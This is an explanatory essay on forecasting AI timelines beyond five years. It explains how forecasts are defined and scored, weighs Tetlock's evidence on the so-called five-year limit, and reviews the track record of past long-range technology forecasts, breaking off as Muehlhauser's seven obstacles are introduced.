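# Forecasting AI Timelines Beyond Five Years: Limits, Track Record and Reasons to Decline

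## What an AI timeline forecast says and how forecasts are scored

An AI timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of ability or effect. Company founders, survey teams and forecasting platforms publish these forecasts, and governments, charities and people choosing careers use them to plan. They cover anything from a single kind of work to a change in society as large as the Industrial Revolution, and their dates run from next year to well into the next century. A forecast's horizon is the time between when it is made and the date it concerns. A forecast made in December 2026 about December 2036 has a horizon of ten years. Forecasts with horizons over five years are called long-range.

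Suppose a funder is planning a ten-year programme, from 2027 to 2036, to retrain people who work remotely at a computer. She asks three experts when AI will be able to do most remote work. The first says 2029, the second says it will probably happen between 2028 and 2066, and the third declines to give a date.

The funder can put 2029 in a plan, but she cannot tell whether the expert thinks that year is nearly certain, an even bet, or only slightly likelier than any other. From the range, she learns that AI might overtake the programme in its second year or arrive thirty years after it closes, but she still needs the odds that go with it. She learns least from the refusal, because that expert may have no view at all, or may have a detailed one and not want to reduce it to a single year. It is quite possible that all three experts believe the same thing.

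### Which event the date refers to

The funder has to define the event before she asks for a date. Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, a 2026 essay by the philosopher Toby Ord, reproduces forecasts that three AI researchers made in 2023 for the year in which AI could replace 99% of fully remote jobs. That threshold is much stricter than "most remote work", so an expert who has it in mind will give her a later date.

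Many timelines concern something broader, most often called artificial general intelligence (AGI). The term roughly means AI that does most valuable intellectual work at least as well as people, but forecasters define it differently. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of the human labour. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, uses the term for a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. According to The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026), he would test for AGI by training a system only on what people knew up to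 1911 and seeing whether it could derive general relativity. A system might well meet only one of these standards.

Surveys of AI researchers use the term high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, defines it as the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. This includes physical tasks, so the bar is higher than the Forecasting Research Institute's. The survey team told respondents to consider feasibility rather than adoption, and to assume that science continues without major disruption, so the forecasts exclude events such as a war that halts research.

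Transformative AI is AI that changes society on a very large scale, whatever its design. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, traces the term to Holden Karnofsky, who in 2016 meant a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. The review also distinguishes the first existence of a capability, perhaps inside one company, from its wide use and from measurable effects on the economy. A computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs before 2045 can therefore both be right. The funder of a retraining programme should ask about effects on jobs as well as what a laboratory could demonstrate.

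### A probability spread over years

A complete forecast divides 100% of the probability among the years in which the event might happen and the possibility that it never will. The table shows an invented example of one forecaster's view, at the end of 2026, of when AI will be able to do most remote work.

| Period | Chance that it happens in this period | Chance that it has happened by the end |
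|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 5% | 5% |
| 2028 | 9% | 14% |
| 2029 | 12% | 26% |
| 2030 | 9% | 35% |
| 2031 | 7% | 42% |
| 2032 | 5% | 47% |
| 2033 | 4% | 51% |
| 2034–2036 | 9% (3% a year) | 60% |
| 2037–2046 | 16% | 76% |
| 2047–2066 | 14% | 90% |
| Later or never | 10% | |

The forecaster's most likely single year for AI to arrive, the mode, is 2029. She gives only a 26% chance that it will arrive by the end of that year, so she thinks it will probably arrive later. Her median, the date by which she thinks AI is as likely as not to have arrived, falls in 2033. Her 80% interval runs from a date in 2028, by which she gives arrival a 10% chance, to the end of 2066, by which she gives it a 90% chance. These dates are far apart because the distribution is lopsided. AI cannot arrive before the forecast begins, but there is no limit to how late it could arrive, and every way research might stall adds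 a little probability to distant years.

These experts may all have had this table in mind. The one who answered 2029 may have given its mode, the one who answered 2028 to 2066 may have given its 80% interval, and the one who declined may think that no single year sums it up. None of them gave the funder the figure she most needs, the chance that the event happens before her programme ends. In the table, that chance is 60%.

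Real forecasts have this shape. The Forethought essay includes Daniel Kokotajlo's distribution for when AI will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Kokotajlo is known for forecasting early dates, and his mode is 2028, but he gives only a 27% chance that such AI will arrive by then. His median is 2030, and his 80% interval runs from 2027 to some point after 2050.

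Journalists have confused a forecast's mode with its median. Kokotajlo co-wrote AI 2027, a scenario published in April 2025 and named for the year its writers then thought most likely. When the group published a new model some months later, several newspapers compared the old mode with a new median and reported the gap as a delay. According to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median had actually moved from 2028 to the end of 2030.

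A date from a survey involves more processing. Grace and colleagues asked each researcher for three pairs of a year and a probability, fitted a smooth curve to each person's pairs, and then averaged the curves. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both the fitting and the averaging take judgement. The wording of the question also affects the result. The averaged curve from October 2023 gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. Individual answers varied so widely that 2047 may not be close to what any particular respondent believed.

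A headline date can also depend on a condition. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel for the chance that, before 2100, most panelists will agree that AGI exists. The median answer was 80%. Assuming this happens, the experts gave 2050 as their median year, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Multiplying these conditional chances by 80% gives roughly 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, though medians from different questions do not combine exactly. A funder who reads "AGI by 2050" as a 50% chance therefore overstates the panel's estimate by about ten percentage points.

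One entry in the State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) reads, in full, "AGI 2027", with neither a definition nor a probability. Hassabis now expects AGI in 2028 or 2029, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026). He has a definition but gives no odds. His co-founder Shane Legg has raised his probability of AGI by 2028 from 50% to 65%, Inc. Russia reports. No one can check a bare date until someone supplies a definition and a probability. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* first defines Anthropic's phrase "powerful AI" precisely, then puts the chance of it by early 2027 at about 6%.

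### Keeping score

Once a forecaster has attached a probability to a definite event and date, other people can mark it. The usual mark is the Brier score, the squared gap between the probability *f* and the outcome *x*, where *x* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

(*f* − *x*)²

A forecaster's overall score is the average across her forecasts, and lower is better. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues work through the basic cases in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*. Someone who says 90% scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if the event happens and (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 if it doesn't. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25 every time. Compared with always saying 50%, saying 90% improves the score by 0.24 when the event happens and worsens it by 0.56 when it doesn't, so it is better only if such events happen more than 70% of the time. Squaring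 the error also rewards forecasters for stating what they believe. Someone who believes the probability is 70% can expect a score of 0.21 if she says so and 0.25 if she exaggerates to 90%.

In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) reports that he had given a 7% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of a few famous mathematics problems that each carry a $1 million prize, by December 2027. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge published a computer-checked proof, written with Anthropic's model Claude, of one of these problems, the Riemann hypothesis. Inc. Russia reported that the proof had passed all the main independent technical checks by 27 November, but that the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prizes, had not yet officially recognised the problem as solved. If the proof counts as a solution, Todd's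 7% scores (0.07 − 1)² = 0.86. If the forecast requires the institute's recognition, nobody can score it yet.

A single bad score does not show that a forecaster is bad, since events with a 7% chance happen about 7% of the time. Judging a forecaster requires knowing their calibration, which is how closely the probabilities they state match how often the events occur. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen, and their 80% intervals contain the true answer about 80% of the time. Todd counts three outcomes inside his intervals and two outside, both because AI moved faster than he expected, but five forecasts are far too few to measure calibration.

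A forecaster can also be well calibrated just by repeating the base rate, which is how often events of a given kind have happened in the past. Tetlock and colleagues asked 42 questions about whether particular countries or groups would declare themselves nuclear powers, and within 25 years the answer was yes for five of them, or 12%. A forecaster who had known that figure in advance and given it as the answer to all 42 would have had perfect calibration while rating Pakistan no likelier than Sweden. The Brier score would have been about 0.10, much better than 0.25, because most of the events never happened. A low score on rare events therefore means little unless it is compared with the score for repeating the base rate.

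AGI has no base rate of its own, so forecasters have to borrow one from events they consider similar, and their choice of events strongly affects the forecast. For example, adding Iceland and Fiji to the list of possible nuclear powers would have lowered the 12% figure without changing anything about the world.

### From a yearly chance to a ten-year chance

An expert might also answer the funder with a rate, such as 5% a year. To turn that into a chance for the whole programme, start from the event not happening. If its chance is *f* in each year, the chance of getting through one year without it is 1 − *f*, and the chance of getting through *T* years in a row is (1 − *f*) multiplied by itself *T* times. The chance that it happens at least once is whatever remains:

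1 − (1 − *f*)^*T*

Tetlock and colleagues illustrate this with nuclear war. A risk of 1% a year becomes 63.4% over a century, because the chance of no war in 100 years is 0.99 to the power of 100, or 36.6%. People who add the yearly risks get 100%, and people who average them get 1%. For the funder, 5% a year comes to 40% over ten years.

The formula holds only if the chance is the same every year and the years are independent, and both assumptions are doubtful for AI. In the invented table, if the event has not happened by the end of 2028, its chance in 2029 is 12 in 86, or 14%. If it has still not happened by the end of 2035, its chance in 2036 is 3 in 43, or 7%. A forecaster could reasonably expect this decline, because several years without the event would be evidence that current methods lack something. She would then be wrong to give the funder a single yearly rate for the whole decade.

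### What "declining to predict" can mean

People use the phrase for at least three positions, and the funder ought to find out which one her expert holds.

Some experts give no date. Sarma and colleagues offer no definitive timeline to AGI because "such precision would be misleading", and they advise planners to prepare for a range of futures. An expert can decline to name a year and still hold detailed probabilities. AI 2027 says it cannot confidently predict a specific year, but it publishes whole probability distributions.

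Other forecasters give probabilities only up to a set year. If the invented forecaster had stopped at the end of 2031, the funder would have had a 42% chance by that date and no information about the remaining 58%. That would still be useful, because the chance that something has happened by a given date cannot fall as the date moves later, so the chance by 2036 must be at least 42%. The State of AI Report also keeps to a fixed window, though more by habit than as a declared limit. It makes predictions for the coming year and then grades them, with 69 so far since 2018.

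A very wide range is still a forecast, though it can sound like a refusal to give one. In the Forethought essay, Ord's 80% interval for transformative AI runs from 3 years to 100, with a median of 2038. He imagines a policymaker looking at a distribution like Kokotajlo's and concluding that the expert has no idea when it will happen. Ord thinks this is a pretty good summary, though it undersells the information in the curve. His own interval implies a 10% chance within three years and a 10% chance of a wait longer than a century, and he puts the chance within five years at about one in five. The funder can plan with those numbers, and in the early 2030s anyone can calculate the Brier score for the five-year forecast.

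## The five-year limit: where it comes from and what the evidence shows

The belief that experts cannot forecast more than about five years ahead rests largely on the work of one psychologist, Philip Tetlock of the University of Pennsylvania. Between 1984 and 2004, he collected thousands of predictions about elections, wars and economies from academics, pundits and other experts, and scored them against what happened. He published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). Tetlock and Gardner's *Superforecasting* (2015) restated the finding for a general audience. Experts beat chance most easily on questions about the coming year, and their accuracy fell on longer-range questions, "approaching the dart-throwing-chimpanzee level three to five years out", that is, close to random guessing.

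*How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser, 2019), an article for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, quotes a stronger passage from later in the same book. In it, Tetlock writes that there is no evidence that anyone can predict politics or economics ten years out, beyond "the excruciatingly obvious" and the odd lucky hit. He attributes this to the butterfly effect. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz found that entering 0.506 instead of 0.506127 into a weather simulation could produce a dramatically different long-term forecast, and Tetlock thinks small events change the course of history in a similar way. In *Edge Master Class 2015*, a course he taught, Tetlock (2015) added that the few people who beat the chimpanzee at five years still do not beat a simple rule that extends past trends.

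The scores behind the claim don't show that a funder planning a ten-year retraining programme can ignore what experts tell her about its second half.

### What the 2005 scores show

Each expert in Tetlock's study answered questions about four countries, two inside their field and two outside it. Most questions had three possible answers, and the expert gave a probability for each. For example, would a country's economic growth speed up, slow down or stay about the same over the next two years, or the next five? Would the largest party in a legislature lose that position, keep it or strengthen it after the next election, or the next two? Random guessing on these questions would be right a third of the time on average.

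Tetlock called forecasts of one or two years "short-term". His "long-term" forecasts were mostly for three to five years. He also asked about events 10 and 25 years away, but by 2005 only a few of the 10-year forecasts and none of the 25-year ones had come due.

Footnotes to the Open Philanthropy article reprint both groups' scores for calibration and discrimination. On calibration, experts' probabilities missed the actual frequency of events by an average of about 15 percentage points in the short term (one or two years) and 16 in the long term (three to five years). Discrimination measures how well a forecaster separates events that happen from events that don't, and someone who gives every event the same probability scores zero. Experts scored 0.027 in the short term and 0.021 in the long term, which means that their forecasts accounted for about 16% and 13% of the variation in outcomes,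 respectively.

Accuracy declined but kept more than three-quarters of its initial margin over chance. Muehlhauser writes that the differences are smaller than he had assumed when he first heard the claim. The chimpanzee comparison sounds dramatic mainly because the experts were not far above chance even when forecasting one or two years ahead.

The advantage of expertise shrank more. People forecasting outside their own field scored 0.023 for discrimination in the short term, slightly behind the experts, and 0.021 in the long term, level with them. That is a good reason to doubt that a specialist's forecast of the election after next is better than a well-read outsider's. It is very weak evidence about year six, because so few of the long-term forecasts went that far.

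### The Good Judgment Project looked about a year ahead

The term "superforecaster" comes from Tetlock's later research. From 2011 to 2015, IARPA, a research agency for the American intelligence services, ran a forecasting tournament with nearly 500 questions about world affairs, such as whether a country would leave the eurozone within a year. Tetlock's team, the Good Judgment Project, recruited more than 20,000 volunteers and called the best 2% or so superforecasters. Superforecasters now appear on panels about AI timelines, including the Forecasting Research Institute's.

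Muehlhauser reports that most of the project's forecasts looked one to six months ahead. In *Fireside Chat with Philip Tetlock*, an interview with Nathan Labenz, Tetlock said the longest looked 18 to 24 months ahead. The tournament therefore provides no evidence about forecasts five or more years ahead.

The project's results do give some indication of how quickly skill fades. It measured, roughly, how often forecasters were on the right side of 50%. About 375 days before a question closed, ordinary volunteers did no better than chance. Superforecasters did much better than chance at 375 days, and about as well as they did at 125. Tetlock told his class that superforecasters were about as accurate 400 days out as ordinary forecasters were at 80. If their accuracy kept falling that slowly, it would last well beyond a year. Muehlhauser thinks the data are at least compatible with a slow decline,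 but nobody tested whether accuracy lasts that long. If the ordinary volunteers' results were treated as a universal limit, that limit would be about one year.

### Forecasts that came due after 25 years

Tetlock put longer-range questions to 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997. The last of the 25-year forecasts came due in 2022, and Tetlock and colleagues published the scores in 2024.

The researchers chose topics that change rarely and have known causes, to give the forecasters a reasonable chance of being right. The 42 nuclear questions were about countries and groups declaring themselves nuclear powers, with 21 for each year's forecasters. The 1997 group also answered 40 questions about whether borders would change or regions would secede. The researchers counted people as experts if they had worked or written on the subject. That gave them 15 nuclear experts across the two years and nine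 border experts.

The table compares both groups' Brier scores with those of the base-rate rule. The rule is to answer every question with the actual base rate, which was unknown at the time.

| Questions and horizon | Share that changed | Base-rate rule | Experts | Others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear, 5 years | 2% | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear, 10 years | 10% | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| Nuclear, 25 years | 12% | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
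| Borders, 5 years | 10% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 13% | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 23% | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

On nuclear weapons, the experts averaged 0.034 across the three horizons and the non-experts 0.057. At five years the experts only matched the base-rate rule, because there was only one change to predict, Pakistan's tests in 1998. They beat the rule at 10 and 25 years, where a five-year limit implies they should have had no advantage. On the 25-year questions, they gave an average probability of 72% to the changes that happened and 9% to those that didn't, while the non-experts gave 52% and 13%. When the experts gave a change a probability above 50%, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for the non-experts, so they did not succeed by predicting trouble everywhere.

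Expertise did not improve forecasts about borders. Both groups beat the base-rate rule, but only by a small margin for forecasts 25 years ahead, and error grew with the length of the forecast 2.5 times as fast as it did on the nuclear questions. Tetlock and colleagues suggest this is because building a bomb depends on nuclear engineering, which has much clearer principles than the politics of secession.

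The experts' error rose by only about 0.01 on each subject between five and ten years, so neither shows a collapse after year five. The researchers also fitted a curve to the scores and extended it. On that projection, border forecasters would do no better than always saying 50% when forecasting a little over 50 years ahead, while nuclear experts would still do much better than that at 100 years. Twenty-five years of data is too little to support a century-long projection with much confidence, and always saying 50% is an easy baseline to beat when most of the answers are no. But if forecasting stops working beyond some horizon, that horizon seems to differ between subjects by decades.

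This is weak evidence for any general conclusion, as the researchers openly acknowledge. They had few forecasters, who judged about one country a minute. The scale went up in steps of ten percentage points, and the researchers told forecasters to answer zero if they thought a probability was closer to zero than to 10%. As a result, 65% of all answers were zero. The changes on the nuclear list also came from only three countries, India, Pakistan and North Korea. The researchers attribute whatever long-range skill appeared to "posing easy questions in a placid period of history".

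In their data, a single event could have reversed the ranking. In 1997 the nuclear experts gave a 5% chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within ten years, and the others gave 13%. No one did, so the experts scored better. If someone had, the experts' average score on the 10- and 25-year questions would have been 0.85 and the others' 0.73. Experts who give a rare event a lower probability than the public does will appear more skilful until it happens.

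The paper also corrects a misreading of the 2005 book. Tetlock and colleagues write that the original study did not show that forecasting beyond three or five years is futile, and that it "presented no data bearing directly on that controversy". Tetlock is the lead author, so the five-year limit loses much of the authority it got from his name. His remark about ten-year forecasts should also be read differently, because although there was almost no evidence of skill at that range in 2015, hardly anyone had tested for it.

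The researchers suggest testing the limit with a bet. They imagine a sceptic who predicts that expertise gives no advantage beyond five years, with an expected effect size of zero and a standard deviation of 0.1. Across all three horizons, the nuclear experts' advantage had an effect size of 0.40 (the average gap in scores, divided by how much that gap varied between questions). That is four standard deviations from the sceptic's prediction, but it would only mildly surprise an optimist who expected 0.20 with a standard deviation of 0.15. No one has yet run the larger study that could settle such a bet, and it would take years.

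### What carries over to AI

Tetlock and his colleagues deliberately chose slow-moving subjects, but AI changes quickly. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) cites measurements by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, of the longest software tasks that leading models can complete about half the time. The length of those tasks rose from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026, a 180-fold increase in under two years. Most of the borders on Tetlock's list did not move in 25 years. There is no reason to think that five years of AI research are as predictable as five years of border politics.

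The nuclear experts' main skill is also hard to transfer to AGI timelines. They were almost as well calibrated as the non-experts, or the reverse, since the two groups differed little, and nearly all of the experts' advantage came from telling likely countries from unlikely ones. One of them wrote in 1997 that he worried about South Asia and North Korea, and that India and Pakistan were on the edge of declaring. An expert asked about AGI has no list of countries to sort, because the question is when a single event will happen. The closest equivalent in AI might be predicting which jobs or tasks machines will take over first, and an expert could be good at that but badly wrong about the dates.

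In the *Fireside Chat with Philip Tetlock*, Tetlock allows that some long-range predictions are possible where the underlying science is very strong, as with climate and, to some degree, population. AI has something similar in its scaling laws, which describe how models have improved predictably as developers increased their size, training data and computing power. But *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, an OECD working paper by Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026), points out that these laws describe past data and don't guarantee that further scaling will bring useful improvements. AI's predictability probably falls somewhere between that of bomb-building and border disputes, depending on the question. The computing power used in the largest training run of 2032 is partly an engineering matter, but the number of office workers who lose their jobs because of it also depends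 on employers, unions and governments. The funder's question is therefore closer to the border questions, on which experts had no advantage.

A good forecasting record may also be a less reliable guide when conditions change. Tetlock and colleagues expect accuracy to fall faster when events suddenly become more frequent. Their best forecasters came closest to treating risk as steady from year to year. This worked well in a calm period, but the researchers wonder whether it would make the same people more prone to error in a turbulent one. This is speculation, but it is relevant to AI. A forecaster who has done well on one-year questions about elections and bond prices has not shown that she can predict a technology whose rate of progress may change.

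Together, these differences suggest that AI forecasts may stop being useful at shorter horizons than nuclear proliferation forecasts did. They don't show whether the limit is three years, five or twelve. No comparable study has scored a large set of AI forecasts at 5, 10 and 25 years.

### Official reports that stop at 2030

Several public bodies nonetheless limit their work on AI to a fixed window, and in 2026 the favourite end date is 2030.

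Hobbs and colleagues describe four scenarios for AI by 2030, in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. The outcomes range from a plateau at about the level of late 2025 to systems that broadly surpass human abilities. The researchers consider all four scenarios plausible and assign no probabilities. They present the work as help for governments that need to make policy now. The experts they consulted had little confidence in their ability to predict the rate of progress "by 2030 and beyond". Limiting the scenarios to 2030, about four years away, still left the researchers very uncertain.

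The Government Office for Science offers five scenarios for 2030, also without likelihoods. The office says AI is moving so fast that a detailed account of future models would soon be out of date, so the scenarios concentrate on broad outcomes, such as which kinds of thinking people will still do better than machines. That explains why the office describes outcomes rather than individual models, but not why it chose 2030 rather than 2035.

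The office's history suggests that the 2030 end date has little to do with any measured limit. The office made its first scenarios in 2023, and the UK government's *AI 2030 Scenarios Report* also looked ahead to 2030, which was then seven years away. For the 2026 edition the office rewrote the evidence but kept the end date, so the horizon shrank to four years. Neither horizon fits a belief that foresight fails after five years, since the first was two years longer than that and the second a year shorter.

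The World Economic Forum's *Four Futures for Jobs in the New Economy* (2026), which is meant to inform corporate strategy and investment, also looks ahead to 2030. It explores how AI and the supply of skills could shape work until then, a fairly ordinary planning period for a business making decisions in 2026.

The appliedAI Institute's *AI Scenarios for Europe* uses a shorter window of 36 months because, in the institute's view, uncertainty beyond that point compounds until projections are no longer relevant to decisions. The institute points to feedback loops between AI's capabilities, investment and the movement of skilled people. This argument is serious and, unlike Tetlock's data, specific to AI. But it is a judgement about usefulness, which depends on the decision. A company choosing next year's software may have no use for a forecast of 2036, whereas the funder deciding whether to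 pay for training that runs until then has to assume something about that year, with or without a projection.

"Long-term" has no settled length in forecasting. Tetlock's 2005 book used it mainly for three to five years. Muehlhauser reserves "long-range" for ten years or more, and the EA Forum's *Long-range forecasting* notes that there is no agreed definition. The Government Office for Science hopes that its scenarios for 2030 will make "long-term planning" across government more consistent, though they extend only four years ahead. Someone who says that long-term AI forecasts are worthless could therefore mean forecasts for 2030 or for 2050.

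The five-year limit is a convention. Tetlock found that accuracy declines with distance, at a speed that depends on the subject. The finding became associated with five years because most of his scored forecasts in 2005 reached no further than about three to five years. Five years may still be a sensible limit for a particular forecaster, and those who decline to go further have their own reasons. But they need to justify the limit with what they know about AI, because research on political forecasting isn't enough to justify it.

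## How past long-range technology forecasts turned out

If an expert predicts that AI will be doing most remote work by 2036, a funder could start with a base rate before weighing his reasons. The relevant rate is how often people who named a date ten or more years ahead for a new technology turned out to be right. Researchers have calculated the accuracy of long-range forecasts several times, and their figures range from 14% to 76%, largely because they used different criteria for a correct forecast.

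### Four counts

The lowest success rate comes from *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013), which checked whether and when the events in about 300 technology forecasts happened. It counted a forecast as a success if the event happened within 30% of the forecast's horizon on either side of the predicted date, so a forecast made in 1990 for 2000 succeeded if the event happened between 1997 and 2003. Forecasts for up to ten years ahead succeeded 38–39% of the time, and longer ones 14%.

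*Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) reports the highest figure, an average accuracy of 76%. Kott and Perconti collected 81 statements about ground warfare in 2020 from works published in the 1990s and 2000, one of them a novel. At least four of a group of ten senior scientists working for the US Army judged each statement. A statement such as "a tank munition will be laser-guided" scored 1 if anyone in a technologically developed country had tested a finished system, put one on sale or fielded one, even experimentally. A half-true statement scored 0.5.

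*What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002) evaluated forecasts of 100 innovations that the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had listed in 1967 as very likely by 2000. Eight experts rated each forecast on a five-point scale from "Bingo" to "What were they thinking?" About 45% counted as correct, according to *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (Muehlhauser, 2016). Satellite broadcasts to homes and business use of computers received some of the best ratings, and human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives some of the worst. About 80% of the forecasts about computing and communications were correct, compared with about 50% or less in each of the other eight fields.

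The largest count, *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018), covers only forecasts for ten or more years ahead. Open Philanthropy commissioned it and chose the documents, which included United Nations projections, NASA studies and *The Limits to Growth*. Mullins, who had also worked on the 2013 study, used the same 30% rule. Her team found 761 usable forecasts in 16 documents and could determine the outcomes of 435. Of those, 152 (35%) succeeded.

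| Study | Forecasts | Years ahead | Who judged | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fye and colleagues | About 300, on technology | Up to 20 | The researchers | 38–39% up to ten years, 14% beyond |
| Albright | 100, on technology | 33 | Eight experts | About 45% |
| Kott and Perconti | 81, on military technology | 20–29 | Ten US Army scientists | 76% (average score) |
| Mullins | 435, on technology, population, the economy and resources | 10 or more | The researchers | 35% |

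Even under the same rule, the success rate depends heavily on which documents are chosen. Technology forecasts for more than ten years ahead succeeded 14% of the time in the 2013 study, while those for ten or more years ahead succeeded 37% of the time in Mullins's. According to a footnote in the Open Philanthropy article, the funder had looked for documents with substantial analysis and a demanding audience. Careful forecasters may do better, but two samples aren't enough to show it.

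### What counts as right

Kott and Perconti gave a full score to any forecast technology that existed by 2020, however early it had arrived. Under their rule, a 1996 forecast that armies would have a system by 2020 would score 1 if armies had it in 2001, but it would fail under the 30% rule. Early arrivals still count for the retraining programme, so Kott and Perconti's more lenient rule is closer to what the funder wants to know.

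Kott and Perconti's 76% is generous in other ways too. They dropped statements too vague to judge and removed the forecasters' caveats, so "it is possible, if research succeeds" became a claim that the technology would exist. They also didn't count technologies that arrived without being forecast, which they call a profound limitation because an army can lose a war to a weapon it failed to foresee. Kott was chief scientist of the US Army Research Laboratory and Perconti its director. Their conclusion that such forecasts can guide spending on long-term research suits their laboratory, which does such research. These points don't make the figure wrong, but it measures how many of the listed technologies came to exist, which is much easier to forecast than when they would arrive.

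Both studies that used the 30% rule report that events came before the forecast date about as often as after it, but this comparison leaves out events that hadn't happened. Mullins ran her statistics on 423 forecasts, after removing 12 with extreme errors, and 187 of the predicted events had not happened. Some of those 187 forecasts only said that an existing state of affairs would continue. The rest were either too early or wrong altogether, so the even split among the other forecasts doesn't show that forecasters are neither too hopeful nor too cautious.

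### Comparisons with random guessing

The 2013 study concluded that long-term forecasts did worse than random guessing, as the philosopher Christian Tarsney notes in *The epistemic challenge to longtermism*. Mullins concluded that every forecasting method in her sample did better than random guessing. Muehlhauser finds neither study's version of a random guess convincing, and the way Mullins built hers shows why.

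Mullins assumed that an event was equally likely to happen in any of 59 years, the sum of the longest horizon in her data (36 years) and the largest error she kept (23 years). Under that assumption, random guesses would succeed 21% of the time, averaged over all horizons. A longer span would lower that rate and a shorter one would raise it, and the choice of 59 years is arbitrary. She also tested only whether a method did significantly worse than 21%. Expert opinion succeeded 17% of the time, but the difference could easily be due to chance, so she lists it among the methods that beat guessing. The test can't support that conclusion, because failing to show that experts did worse than guessing doesn't show that they did better.

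Many of the forecasts weren't about dates. In 1975 NASA forecast which antennas its deep-space stations would have in 1985. The forecast described the stations correctly, but they had already had those antennas in 1972, so the study recorded an error of 13 years. A 1978 forecast put the share of Canadian women in registered employment in 1990 at 55.2%. The true figure was 58.5%, and the forecast failed under the 30% rule because employment had passed 55% slightly too early, in 1985. Mullins states that the data contain no forecasts that something would not happen, but Muehlhauser found one. It said that fusion power would not be a significant source of energy in 2000, so it can't sensibly be compared with a randomly chosen year.

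The 30% rule is also more lenient on longer forecasts, since it allows an error of three years on a ten-year forecast and nine years on a thirty-year one. Mullins reports that distance made no difference, because forecasts succeeded 34% of the time at ten years, 33% at 11 to 20 years and 36% beyond that. But by her own table, a blind guess would succeed 12% of the time at ten years, 22% at twenty and 32% at thirty. The ten-year forecasts did almost three times as well as guessing, while those for more than 20 years ahead did little better. The ten-year group has only 47 forecasts and the blind guess is an artificial baseline, but on these figures accuracy does fall with distance.

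### The 1964 experts and their "high-IQ machines"

Mullins's findings about expert opinion come almost entirely from one RAND study, which supplied 60 of the 61 forecasts she classifies under that method. *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (Gordon and Helmer, 1964) asked experts about the next 50 years using the Delphi method, a structured poll in which people answer separately, see a summary of the group's answers and then answer again. The method is meant to let people share information without the most senior or persuasive person deciding the outcome. The researchers approached about 150 people and 82 took part, roughly half of them RAND staff or consultants. Six panels, on scientific breakthroughs, population, automation, space, war prevention and weapons, each received four questionnaires about two months apart.

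The panel on breakthroughs began by listing inventions that the world needed and could have within 50 years. The researchers cut the list to 49, and each expert spread a probability for each invention over a series of periods, much like the hypothetical table for remote work. The researchers then found the year by which each expert gave the invention a 50% chance. The median year for reliable weather forecasts was 1975. A quarter of the panel gave a year before 1972, and a quarter gave one after 1988.

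The panel's forecasts could change a lot between rounds. Its median date for the wide use of drugs to control personality was 2050 in one round and 2000 in the next, when the researchers worded the question more precisely. They could not tell whether the wording had caused the change, because the panel's membership had changed too.

Muehlhauser quotes a 1964 forecast that by 2000 automation would have advanced from "many menial robot services" to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines", and asks what would qualify. If beating people at chess is enough, the forecast came true in 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue defeated the world champion. But no machine in 2000 could reason across many subjects, so by that standard the forecast was a couple of decades early. The experts who made the forecast also thought automation might cause serious social upheaval, and almost all of them accepted that governments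 would have to regulate it.

RAND's review of the 1964 study, Bauman (2020), *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?*, counted artificial organs and automatic translation among the successes, and the control of gravity and a world population of 8 billion in 2100 among the failures. The population had almost reached 8 billion by 2020. Mullins is harsher, counting only 10 of the 61 expert forecasts as successes, though sometimes for odd reasons. The 1964 study expected armies to have a "lightweight, rocket-type personnel armament" by 1984. The bazooka fitted that description in 1942, so the forecast failed by 42 years. Mullins says that in such cases her researchers suspected they had misunderstood what the forecasters meant.

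The experts' uncertainty and disagreement were also lost between the poll and the scoring. The forecast on Muehlhauser's list, drawn from Mullins's data, is that reliable weather forecasts "will be in use between 1972 and 1988". Those years mark the middle half of the panel. The experts had given probabilities and differed with each other, but half a century later they are recorded as jointly predicting a result within a 16-year window.

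### Muehlhauser's seven obstacles

Muehlhauser had hoped Mullins's study would show how much a grantmaker could rely on long-range forecasts. But he concluded that it is hard to learn much from records of past forecasts, and gave seven reasons.

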